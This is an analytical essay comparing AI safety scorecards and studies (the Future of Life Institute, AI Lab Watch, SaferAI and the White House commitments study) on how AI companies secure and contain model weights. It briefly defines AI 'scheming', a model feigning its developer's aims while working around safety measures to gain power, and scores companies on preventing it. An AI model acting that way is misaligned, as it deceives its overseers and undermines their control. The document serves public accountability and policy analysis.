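Leaders' stated estimates of the risk of catastrophe are part of the evidence behind the overall score, so the two are not independent measures. Anthropic's entry, for example, records Amodei's 25 per cent estimate and describes the company's leaders as among the most consistent in raising extreme risks. Any agreement between the estimates and the scores would therefore come partly from counting the same statements in both.

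Two other indicators add to the overlap. One covers whether the company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed. The other, under Existential Safety, covers whether the company has published a credible strategy for preventing catastrophe, which is unlikely if its leaders dismiss the danger. At equal weights, the three indicators make up 7.5 per cent of the overall score, more than five times containment's share. Going from an F to an A on all three would add 0.3 to the overall score, much less than the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral, so the overlap cannot produce the broad ranking. It could still change the order of companies with similar scores, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

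The reviewers' own opinions may also affect the grades, since a panel worried about catastrophe might favor companies whose leaders share its fears. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concern. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. But the grades show little sign of such a bias. Musk's company received a failing grade despite his long record of warnings, and Google DeepMind finished behind OpenAI although Hassabis now sounds more worried than Altman.

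### The finding that rhetoric outpaces conduct

One of the July edition's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The Future of Life Institute concludes that the reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, it bears directly on whether leaders' fears predict how companies behave.

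The evidence is mostly about politics. For Google DeepMind, the reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public statements with Google's political conduct, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". For xAI, they contrasted Musk's personal support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, with the company's silence on most other policy questions. They had more to say about OpenAI, which opposed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and backtracked on legislation in Illinois within a month. They also noted its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. The institute cites a similar reversal by Altman, who urged senators in 2023 to introduce federal licences and outside audits for AI, then told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in the field.

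Lobbying is indirect evidence of what a leader believes. Someone can fear catastrophe and still think a particular bill is badly written, or prefer one federal law to several state ones. At Google the gap is also partly between Hassabis and the parent company, which has its own political interests. That explanation does not apply to Musk, and the criticism of his company, xAI, goes beyond lobbying. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and found that no procedure links the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to decisions about releasing a model. This comes closer to showing a worried leader whose company takes few precautions, although the reviewers had less information about xAI than about the companies that answered the survey.

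The finding does not include Anthropic, even though the institute's evidence shows a similar gap there. The company has weakened its promises as Amodei's warnings have become sharper. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and turned several binding commitments, including one to consider pausing development, into recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The institute reports this under a separate finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause.

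The reviewers probably left Anthropic out of the finding on rhetoric because they considered its engagement with lawmakers generally positive. If they had judged conduct by what happened to the pause pledges, they would have included it. So whether the company with the highest stated estimate of the risk of catastrophe appears to act on that estimate depends on the test used.

None of the evidence for the finding concerns weight security, so a company that lobbies against regulation might still protect its models well. But if companies' statements don't reliably predict their conduct, the promises in their safety frameworks are doubtful too, and the reviewers had almost no other evidence about containment.

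## AI Lab Watch's security scores

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard on which one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, rates seven AI companies on what they do about extreme risks. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's index, it has a separate score for security, but five of the seven companies get 0 per cent and the best gets 5 per cent. The scores describe the companies as of 13 July 2025, and Stein-Perlman has not maintained the site since September 2025.

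### How the scorecard works

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024 and ran it alone, without funding. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) explained that he had hoped to attract public attention, but decided before the launch that he was not on track to, and published mainly to get feedback. He thought a scorecard would need the backing of a credible organisation, criteria that more people agreed with, and recognised experts to do the scoring in order to attract attention. He expected someone else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute's index, which fits that description quite well, appeared about seven months later.

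AI Lab Watch replaced its original scorecard in May 2025. It redid the content from scratch, according to its *I made a new safety scorecard*, so a company's 2024 and 2025 scores are not comparable.

Stein-Perlman lists actions that would make AI safer, then looks for public evidence that each company has taken them. He groups these criteria into seven categories and weights both the criteria and the categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how much they reveal about a company. The table gives the scores for July 2025, in per cent.

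| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Prep for extreme security** | **12** | **3** | **5** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
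| Risk info sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **100** | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

"Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. The overall score is the weighted average of the seven categories. For Anthropic it is:

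**0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 ≈ 27.5**

The same sum gives the published overall score for the other companies too, apart from small differences due to rounding.

None of AI Lab Watch's category descriptions mentions what a company's leaders say about catastrophe, so its scores, unlike the Future of Life Institute's grades, should not depend on leaders' stated estimates of the risk.

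Stein-Perlman gives little credit for promises unless the public can tell what they guarantee. Soon after the launch, a commenter called Dan H complained that the scorecard ignored OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027 because OpenAI's computing power was growing exponentially. Dan H answered that he had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much. The scorecard is built from public information, so it can't count private remarks like these, though they may well be true.

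### What the security category covers

The security category, "Prep for extreme security", covers whether a company is preparing so that, by the time AI "massively boosts R&D", it can protect its model weights and code against top-priority operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities. RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand the same attackers.

A company can therefore earn credit before it reaches SL5 if it is visibly preparing. That fits Stein-Perlman's view that no company should adopt SL5 alone. In his August 2025 essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he argued that companies should ideally sprint for SL5 together. If that cost too much, a company should at least have substantially better security than its rivals, prepare to demonstrate it, say openly that the rush to build AI has left security in a bad state, and try to get other companies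 to improve theirs at the same time.

Security makes up 12 per cent of AI Lab Watch's overall score, more than eight times the share that containment would have in the Future of Life Institute's index if all its indicators counted equally. That is enough to change the ranking, since full marks for security would have raised OpenAI's overall score to about 29 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's.

Security still has less weight than Stein-Perlman's own views would suggest. It has the same weight as misuse prevention, which concerns harmful requests made through a company's API, although he wrote in the August essay that security was more important and much harder. The most likely explanation is that a category also loses weight when its criteria reveal little, and public information reveals little about security.

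In 2024, Dan H said that Google probably had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience protecting valuable assets. He said, for example, that Google used YubiKeys, small physical keys that staff need to log in, while other companies did not do even that reliably. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information. He asked for criteria that would reflect Google's strengths. Dan H thought a checklist might be possible but didn't know what a good one would contain.

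### Five companies at zero

In the rebuilt scorecard, Google DeepMind has the highest security score, at 5 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 3 per cent. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all score 0. Security added about 0.6 points to Google DeepMind's overall score and 0.4 to Anthropic's. Removing the category would not change the companies' overall ranking.

A company that scores 0 may still protect its weights from ordinary criminals, because the category is about the most capable attackers. It could also be preparing for state attackers in private, or have published plans that Stein-Perlman thought too vague to count.

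The scorecard gives both OpenAI and xAI a zero, but he evidently thought OpenAI was better protected. Six weeks after the date of these scores, he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and called xAI's claim to be secure against criminals "very implausible".

Microsoft scored 0. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so Dan H's argument about experience applies to it as much as to Google. If the category measured general competence at security, Microsoft should be near the top. Its score more likely reflects that the company had published almost nothing about protecting AI models from state attackers.

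Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both published plans that set a high level of security for future models. Stein-Perlman found both plans unsatisfactory in the August essay, but OpenAI had only promised to write a higher standard later, and xAI had said nothing about future security. This difference would explain why two companies scored a little and the others nothing. If so, the row mostly reflects who had published a plan for strong security, and is weak evidence of how hard the weights were to steal in July 2025.

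The seven companies make 21 pairs. Five companies score 0, so the ten pairs among them are ties. Another ten pairs match Google DeepMind or Anthropic with a company at 0. In the last pair, Google DeepMind leads Anthropic by two percentage points, or about a quarter of a point in the overall score. Stein-Perlman describes his scores as largely judgement calls, so a slightly more generous reading of one Anthropic document might have reversed that order. It is safest to read the scores as separating only two groups, with a little visible preparation at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and none at the other five companies.

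These scores are little help in testing whether fear of catastrophe leads to better security. Dario Amodei's Anthropic scored slightly above 0 and Elon Musk's xAI scored 0, although both men have given high estimates of the danger. Meta, whose chief executive has called some of these dangers theoretical, has the same score as xAI. Musk's fears may have had no effect on xAI's security. They could also have had a fairly large effect, such as raising the company from SL1 to SL2, and it would probably still have scored 0.

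The row can support a more limited conclusion, that by mid-2025 none of these seven companies had publicly shown more than slight preparation for the attackers that worry Stein-Perlman most. This holds even if individual scores are off by several points.

### Stein-Perlman's doubts about his numbers

Stein-Perlman writes on the site's front page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". He also warns that his criteria are not exhaustive and that some important things are hard to measure. He said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the 2025 version, that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information.

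A reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing and much better than any substitute that currently exists", and that they conveyed a lot of real information that a more cautious presentation would not. Someone who had worked on the site's design said that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas a table shows them where to look, usually where the companies differ most or where the scores are unusually high or low.

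Another reader thought it silly to put percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 100 per cent, or 50, or 37, would mean. Judging by the method, a company would score 100 per cent if there were public evidence that it had taken every action on Stein-Perlman's list. He weights the actions by his opinion of what matters. A company with that score would not necessarily be safe, because the list leaves things out, and a score of 50 per cent would not mean a company was half as safe. The scores are better for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is doing enough.

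His defence is convincing for some of the categories. In risk assessment, the scores range from 0 to 44 per cent, and a reader can quickly see that three companies did much more than the other four. The security scores hardly vary between companies, so one sentence could convey nearly everything in that row, and a separate score does little to help compare them.

One person made all the judgements, which is a further reason for caution. He applied the same standard to every company, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers each graded only the domains they knew, but nobody else's judgement could balance his. He says openly that he is worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and one reader mistakenly thought he worked at Anthropic. Anthropic comes first overall but second for security, which is some evidence that he was not simply favouring the company.

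### Developers that publish their weights

Critics of the original 2024 scorecard objected that it unfairly penalised developers that publish their weights. One criterion was that a company should release its most powerful models privately or through an API, or at least name a risk finding that would make it stop publishing weights. Other criteria required measures such as checking customers' identities and closing rule-breakers' accounts, which no developer can do consistently once people are running the model on their own computers.

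The critics argued that such measures were not worthwhile for the models of the time, which posed little danger. A developer that assessed its risks carefully and published only weights it had good reason to think harmless could still lose points. One commenter first thought the objection mistaken, but after rereading the criteria he called the problem a bug. He proposed giving companies credit for a credible plan to adopt the measures once their models became powerful enough to need them.

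Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed but said he had put little effort into the problem because he did not think fixing it would change any company's score. This implies that no company publishing its weights at the time had a plan good enough to earn the credit. He suggested that a criterion on identity checks could accept either the checks or proof that the company was ready to introduce them at a stated level of danger. He also pointed out that more detailed criteria would make the scorecard harder to understand.

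Under the compromise, however, companies could earn points just by announcing good intentions. Another commenter thought this would be especially wrong for security, where a company should have to show that its weights were actually protected. He could think of no fully convincing way for a company to show that it was merely able to protect them, though he would give some credit for a server that had withstood well-funded professional testers.

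The 2025 categories avoid much of the original objection. Misuse prevention now covers models that companies offer through an API, and applies once models can enable catastrophic harm. The security category concerns a future period when AI greatly speeds up research. In either category, a company could publish the weights of a weak model today and still earn credit for preparing to protect a dangerous one later. Openness also can't explain the row of zeros, since OpenAI kept its leading models private and scored the same as Meta and DeepSeek.

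The disagreement remains for developers that mean to publish even their most powerful models. In the August essay, Stein-Perlman treats published weights like stolen ones, because whoever holds them can easily disable the safeguards. On that view, a low security score is fair for a developer that publishes a dangerous model. Mistral, which made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index, also told Axios that it was a risk to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone else.

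None of Stein-Perlman's seven categories covers the risk of a few companies controlling the technology. A leader who feared catastrophe and thought this was the greatest danger could publish model weights to prevent it. The company would then score close to 0 for security, however worried its leader was.

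## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates developers' safety frameworks and scores containment separately. Its containment scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI range from 0 to 40 per cent, a much wider spread than the 0 to 5 per cent in AI Lab Watch's security category. But SaferAI now bases its ratings only on the frameworks, so its scores reflect what companies have promised in writing.

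SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also covered research papers and other public documents, and gave marks out of 5. Every company scored far below the 4 that SaferAI required for "strong AI risk management", according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post presenting the results. The second edition, in July 2025, switched to percentages and 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which the SaferAI team revised in March 2026, gives the fullest account of the method.

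SaferAI rated the 12 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. Mistral and Zhipu AI, the developer of Z.ai, made the promise but published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not make the promise. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index therefore have no SaferAI score.

### From 65 criteria to a percentage

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. It deliberately set the standard above what AI companies do today, so low scores are partly due to the design. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions, which correspond to the four Safety Frameworks indicators used by the Future of Life Institute.

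| Dimension | Parts, with their weight in the dimension | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Covering known risks (40%), looking for unknown ones (20%), modelling how risks lead to harm (40%) | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the maximum acceptable risk (35%), turning it into thresholds for action (65%) | 17% |
| Risk treatment | Protective measures (50%), continuous monitoring (50%) | 21% |
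| Risk governance | Decision-making (25%), advice and challenge (20%), audit (20%), board and other oversight (20%), culture (10%), transparency (5%) | 20% |

For every criterion, the researchers gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 25 if the details are sparse, 50 if they are decent but have important gaps, and 100 if nothing could be better. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". They then took weighted averages at each level, from single criteria up to the dimensions, and averaged the four dimensions.

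One researcher scored the first three dimensions in the table, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for each of the 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria), with quotations from the frameworks. Readers can check these scores, which they cannot do with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that matched the highest existing score on each criterion would get only 51 per cent.

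### What companies must publish about containment

SaferAI scores containment in two places. Under risk analysis and evaluation, it checks whether a company has set containment thresholds, which specify how secure a model must be once it reaches a given level of danger. A threshold could be one of RAND's security levels. Half of this score is for describing the thresholds in words and half for making them measurable.

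Under risk treatment, SaferAI rates the **containment measures**, the protections that are supposed to meet those thresholds. It uses three criteria:

- **Definition.** The company should precisely describe its measures for every threshold. SaferAI accepts planned measures as well as ones already in place.
- **Evidence.** The company should show, before a model reaches the relevant level of danger, that the measures will be enough. Simply having a process for gathering such evidence can earn at most 50 per cent.
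- **Outside verification.** The company should have independent experts confirm that the measures are enough, for example through a security audit. It should also explain how it chooses the experts and guarantees their independence.

Definition and evidence form a weighted average. The weights in SaferAI's published table, 35 and 40 per cent, do not add up to 100, but a split of 60 to 40 reproduces the containment scores of all 12 companies. Outside verification replaces that average if it is higher:

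**containment measures = the larger of (0.6 × definition + 0.4 × evidence) and outside verification**

A detailed public description of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Under this rule, a company that publishes little for that reason can still get full marks by committing to a rigorous independent check. None of the 12 companies gained from the rule, because no company's outside verification score exceeded its average for the other two criteria. Promises of outside security checks did earn some credit elsewhere in the ratings. OpenAI, for instance, got 50 per cent on a monitoring criterion because it had committed to regular third-party security audits.

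At the published weights, containment measures make up this share of the overall score:

**1/4 × 0.50 × 0.35 ≈ 4.4%**

Containment thresholds add another 1.7 per cent, bringing the total to about 6 per cent. That is roughly four times containment's share of the Future of Life Institute's index at equal weights, and half the weight of security in AI Lab Watch.

### How Anthropic got 40 per cent

Anthropic's score for containment measures starts with 50 per cent for definition. The company described the measures in its lower security standard in detail, under six headings, but for its higher standard gave only the outcomes it wanted. It received 25 per cent for evidence, because it committed to testing its measures but did not show in advance that they would meet the threshold. The average is:

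**0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40**

Anthropic got 25 per cent for outside verification because it planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. This score has no effect because it is below 40 per cent.

The 40 per cent then joins the scores for the other protective measures. Anthropic got 40 per cent for its safeguards against misuse and 14 per cent for its plans to show that a model with dangerous abilities would not cause harm. With weights of 35, 35 and 30 per cent, the three come to about 32. Averaging that with 51 for continuous monitoring gives about 41 for risk treatment. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions:

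**(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34**

Containment measures contribute less than 2 of these 34 points. Anthropic leads the overall ranking mainly because of its governance commitments, such as making an executive responsible for the framework and protecting staff who report violations of it.

### The scores of the five developers

The table shows the five companies' overall and containment scores as percentages. An appendix to the paper gives Anthropic, Meta and xAI overall scores one percentage point higher than the table does.

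| Company | Overall | Containment thresholds | Definition | Evidence | Outside verification | Containment measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 25 | **40** |
| OpenAI | 33 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | **40** |
| Meta | 21 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 0 | **10** |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 63 | 25 | 25 | 0 | **25** |
| xAI | 16 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

OpenAI shares the highest score for containment measures but has the lowest for containment thresholds. It described many of its protections but did not state how strong an attacker they had to withstand. Google DeepMind earned the best threshold score of the five by tying its thresholds to RAND's security levels, but it wrote much less about how it would reach them. When the two containment scores are combined using their weights in the overall score, Anthropic gets 37 per cent, Google DeepMind 36, OpenAI 30, Meta 18 and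 xAI 4. OpenAI therefore ranks above Google DeepMind on measures alone, but below it when thresholds are included.

Small judgements also matter here. If the researchers had rated Google DeepMind's definition of its measures one step higher, at 50 per cent, the company's score for containment measures would have matched the 40 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about such steps. The gap between those three companies and xAI is less sensitive to these judgements, because xAI's framework contained almost nothing to assess beyond a claim that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

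Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they apply to the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI each published two frameworks during the study, and SaferAI read the more recent one from each company.

### Rating a promise and rating a practice

Amazon scored highest of the 12 companies on containment measures, at 74 per cent. Its framework has nearly three pages on security infrastructure, including the encryption standards it uses. Amazon may well protect its models better than Anthropic or OpenAI does, because it runs a huge cloud business, but Google has similar experience and scored 25 per cent. In his 2025 estimate of security levels, Dean thought Google might be a level ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both scored higher than Google here. Unless he was badly wrong, the order of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly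 reflects how much each company wrote in its framework.

Microsoft is another example, with 49 per cent from SaferAI for containment measures, more than Anthropic got, and 0 from AI Lab Watch for security. The two results are compatible because Stein-Perlman looked for preparation against the most capable states, while SaferAI looked for detailed commitments of any strength. A company that set its thresholds low enough could get a high score from SaferAI by thoroughly describing measures that would stop only ordinary criminals.

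Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a company has described a process but not whether the process works. They also note that, as a measure of a company's practices, a score is too low if the company does more than it publishes and too high if it fails to do what it promised.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. It nevertheless shares the top score, 75 per cent, on SaferAI's criterion for reporting risks to the public. It also ties for the highest score among the 12 companies for the commitment to safety that its framework expresses, but scores 0 for containment measures. The gap between those two scores is striking for a company whose owner, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade, although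 a framework reflects only a small part of what the company does.

SaferAI rates published frameworks, so a company that weakens a commitment can score lower than one that leaves the text alone and privately fails to meet it. Anthropic weakened the part of its higher security standard that dealt with insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that required the standard. SaferAI says that this change, and the lack of a justification for it, kept Anthropic's score down. Anthropic may have deserved the lower score, but the method gives companies no credit for making their documents match what they can do.

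The wording of SaferAI's ratings blurs the difference between what companies promise and what they do. SaferAI's site said it rated companies' "risk management practices", according to a passage reposted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* That description would better fit the first edition, which used a wider range of evidence. The scale for the newer ratings also mentions "implementation" at several levels, though the researchers had only the frameworks as evidence.

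### Why SaferAI rates documents all the same

SaferAI narrowed its ratings to frameworks for three reasons. First, a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a research paper or model card records what it did once. Anthropic, for instance, described in 2022 how it tested models for unforeseen dangers, but SaferAI could not tell from that description whether the company still did so. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, so counting everything would favour them. Third, model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that comparing them would be unreliable.

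Stelling and colleagues say their criteria cover what companies ought to publish, in reply to the complaint that a company may be well protected without disclosing it. They say a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They add that public ratings can show companies what their rivals have already found feasible, and can embarrass those with weaker frameworks into improving. Amazon's three pages make it harder for others to argue that detailed security commitments are impractical, though the researchers note that a company further from the frontier may promise more easily because it faces less pressure to deliver.

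This is a good reason to use the ratings for public accountability. It is a weaker reason to use them to judge which company protects its model weights best, because a thief has to get past the actual defences, whether or not anyone has described them. The scores are also a weak guide to how much a leader's fear makes them willing to spend on security. Writing a detailed commitment costs very little compared with building the isolated network that SL5 requires, so a company could score well without its leader having spent much on security.

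The law may make it more expensive for developers to break their promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. Such rules encourage companies to keep their commitments, but also to write vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues argue that the legal exposure is partly intended, because companies are supposed to answer for what they put in a framework. But even a $1 million fine is far less than serious protection against a state costs.

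## A study of the promise to the White House to protect weights

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to promise to protect their model weights. Because they all made the same promise, outsiders can check which of them have shown that they are keeping it. SaferAI's ratings can only compare how much companies promised, since each company wrote its own framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked every company that signed. Of the eight commitments, the one on weights got the lowest average score.

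### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Besides protecting weights, the commitments cover testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and labelling AI-made images and sound.

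On weights, the companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The detailed text asks each company to do three things:

- store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment;
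- limit access to people whose jobs require it;
- run a programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets.

Companies also agreed to treat these weights as "core intellectual property", according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

The promise does not cover weights that a company has published. In July 2023 it covered only models more powerful than any then available. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

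None of the companies agreed to be inspected. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the first announcement that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the commitments.

### How a company earns a point

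Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on the commitments' wording. A company gets one point or none for each. Three of the 30 concern weight security, so it makes up 10 per cent of the overall score, close to its 12 per cent share in AI Lab Watch.

| Indicator | What earns the point | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on weights | Security controls that specifically protect the weights | General good practice in cybersecurity or cloud security |
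| Insider programme | A programme to detect insider threats that covers the company's models or AI services | A stated intention, or a similar service sold to customers |
| Limited access | Only staff who need the weights for their role can reach them | Limits on access to data or code |

The researchers accepted only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, policies and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model.

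Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed any disagreements. The two agreed on 363 combinations, or 75.6 per cent. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. The final scores award about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the two scorers were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Only three indicators cover weights, so one changed judgement moves a company's weight-security score by 33 percentage points.

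### The scores

| Company | Overall | Weight security | Weight indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | Controls, limited access |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | Controls, insider programme |
| Google | 77% | 33% | Limited access |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | Controls, limited access |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | Controls |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | None |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | None |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | None |
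| Salesforce | 50% | 0% | None |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% | None |
| Adobe | 37% | 0% | None |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | None |
| Scale AI | 37% | 0% | None |
| Stability AI | 37% | 0% | None |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | 0% or 100% | None, or all by default |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | None |

The overall scores in the table match the number of indicators each company met, and they match the scores in the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings. The text of the full version gives 83 per cent for Anthropic and Microsoft and 80 per cent for Google, but the detailed results do not support those figures.

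The headline average for weight security is 17 per cent, against 52 per cent overall, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The detailed results differ because the researchers give Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Counting those points raises the average to 23 per cent (11 points out of 48) and leaves ten companies at zero. The 17 per cent figure (8 out of 48) treats Palantir as having failed. The conference version gives one figure in its abstract and the other in its results. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, since it has no frontier model weights to guard, which would make the average about 18 per cent (8 out of 45).

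Only Palantir and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, scored any points for weight security. The Forum's six members at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 44 per cent, and the remaining nine companies scored zero. The low average across all the companies therefore reflects companies such as Adobe and Salesforce more than the leading developers. The pattern also fits the commercial motive, since the companies with the most valuable weights had the most reason to protect them and to reassure customers that they were secure.

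Anthropic earned its points for controls to protect weights, such as requiring two people for sensitive actions, and for an insider risk programme in the lower of its security standards. It was the only company with public evidence of such a programme. It missed the point for limited access because it discussed access management in its framework without stating that the limits applied to weights. OpenAI described a secure research environment and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft described security controls specific to its models and a system that logs access requests to spot unusual ones.

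Two of the indicators, the insider programme and limited access, concern insiders, who first appear in RAND's scale at SL3. But the rubric doesn't specify how strong a measure must be or which attackers it must stop, so a company with a token insider programme could earn the same point as one whose programme would catch a professional spy.

### What a zero means

This study still gives the most direct public rating of weight security. It has a separate score for whether a company protects its weights now, which neither AI Lab Watch nor SaferAI offers. The researchers also published a reason for every judgement.

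A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the reasons vary. They found nothing relevant for Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure and Inflection to data and code, but neither mentioned weights. Meta had said it intended to introduce insider threat detection but had not shown that it had done so. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell security services to customers but had not clearly said that they use them for their own models. It would be odd for Salesforce to sell protection against insiders and have none itself, so its zero probably reflects what it publishes more than how well it is protected.

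The researchers did not always score companies consistently. They gave Google its only point for restricting access to people with a business need, citing a general document on how the company protects its production services. They did not mention weights in their explanation, and they gave Cohere nothing for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure. Under the stricter reading they applied to Cohere, Google would have scored zero, the same as Meta. Their explanation for denying Meta the point for limited access is about insider detection. It repeats their explanation for the previous indicator word for word, so it looks like a copying error.

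Google's low score also contrasts with the credit that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers and SaferAI gave it for tying its framework to RAND's security levels. Wang and colleagues cite Google's announcement of that framework as evidence of safety research but give the company no credit for it under weight security, probably because the framework specified how secure future models should be and did not describe controls already in place. Google therefore does better when it is assessed on its plans than on what it has shown that it does.

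### Objections to the method

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish how they were keeping their promises, so a company could do everything it promised and still get zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that the companies made the promises publicly and have said that they support transparency. They add that using only the companies' own publications is fair because each company then controls its score. This reasonably answers the charge of unfairness, but it does not help readers work out whose weights are hardest to steal.

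Another objection is that publishing security measures could help a thief. The researchers agree that complete openness might weaken security, but because at least one company met each indicator, they conclude that the others could probably disclose more without weakening theirs. They are probably right about disclosures this general, since a spy learns almost nothing from the fact that a company has an insider programme. The argument is weaker for more informative details, such as how many people can access the weights, which would be a much better measure of security.

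The commitment also suits some companies badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that governments tailor future commitments to each company's role. They partly correct for the problem by giving companies default points where a commitment doesn't apply. Anthropic, for example, got all four points for labelling AI-made images and sound because its models produce neither. Meta got no default points for protecting weights, although its flagship, Llama 3.3, has public weights. That seems fair, because the promise covers the period before release, when Meta keeps its weights private.

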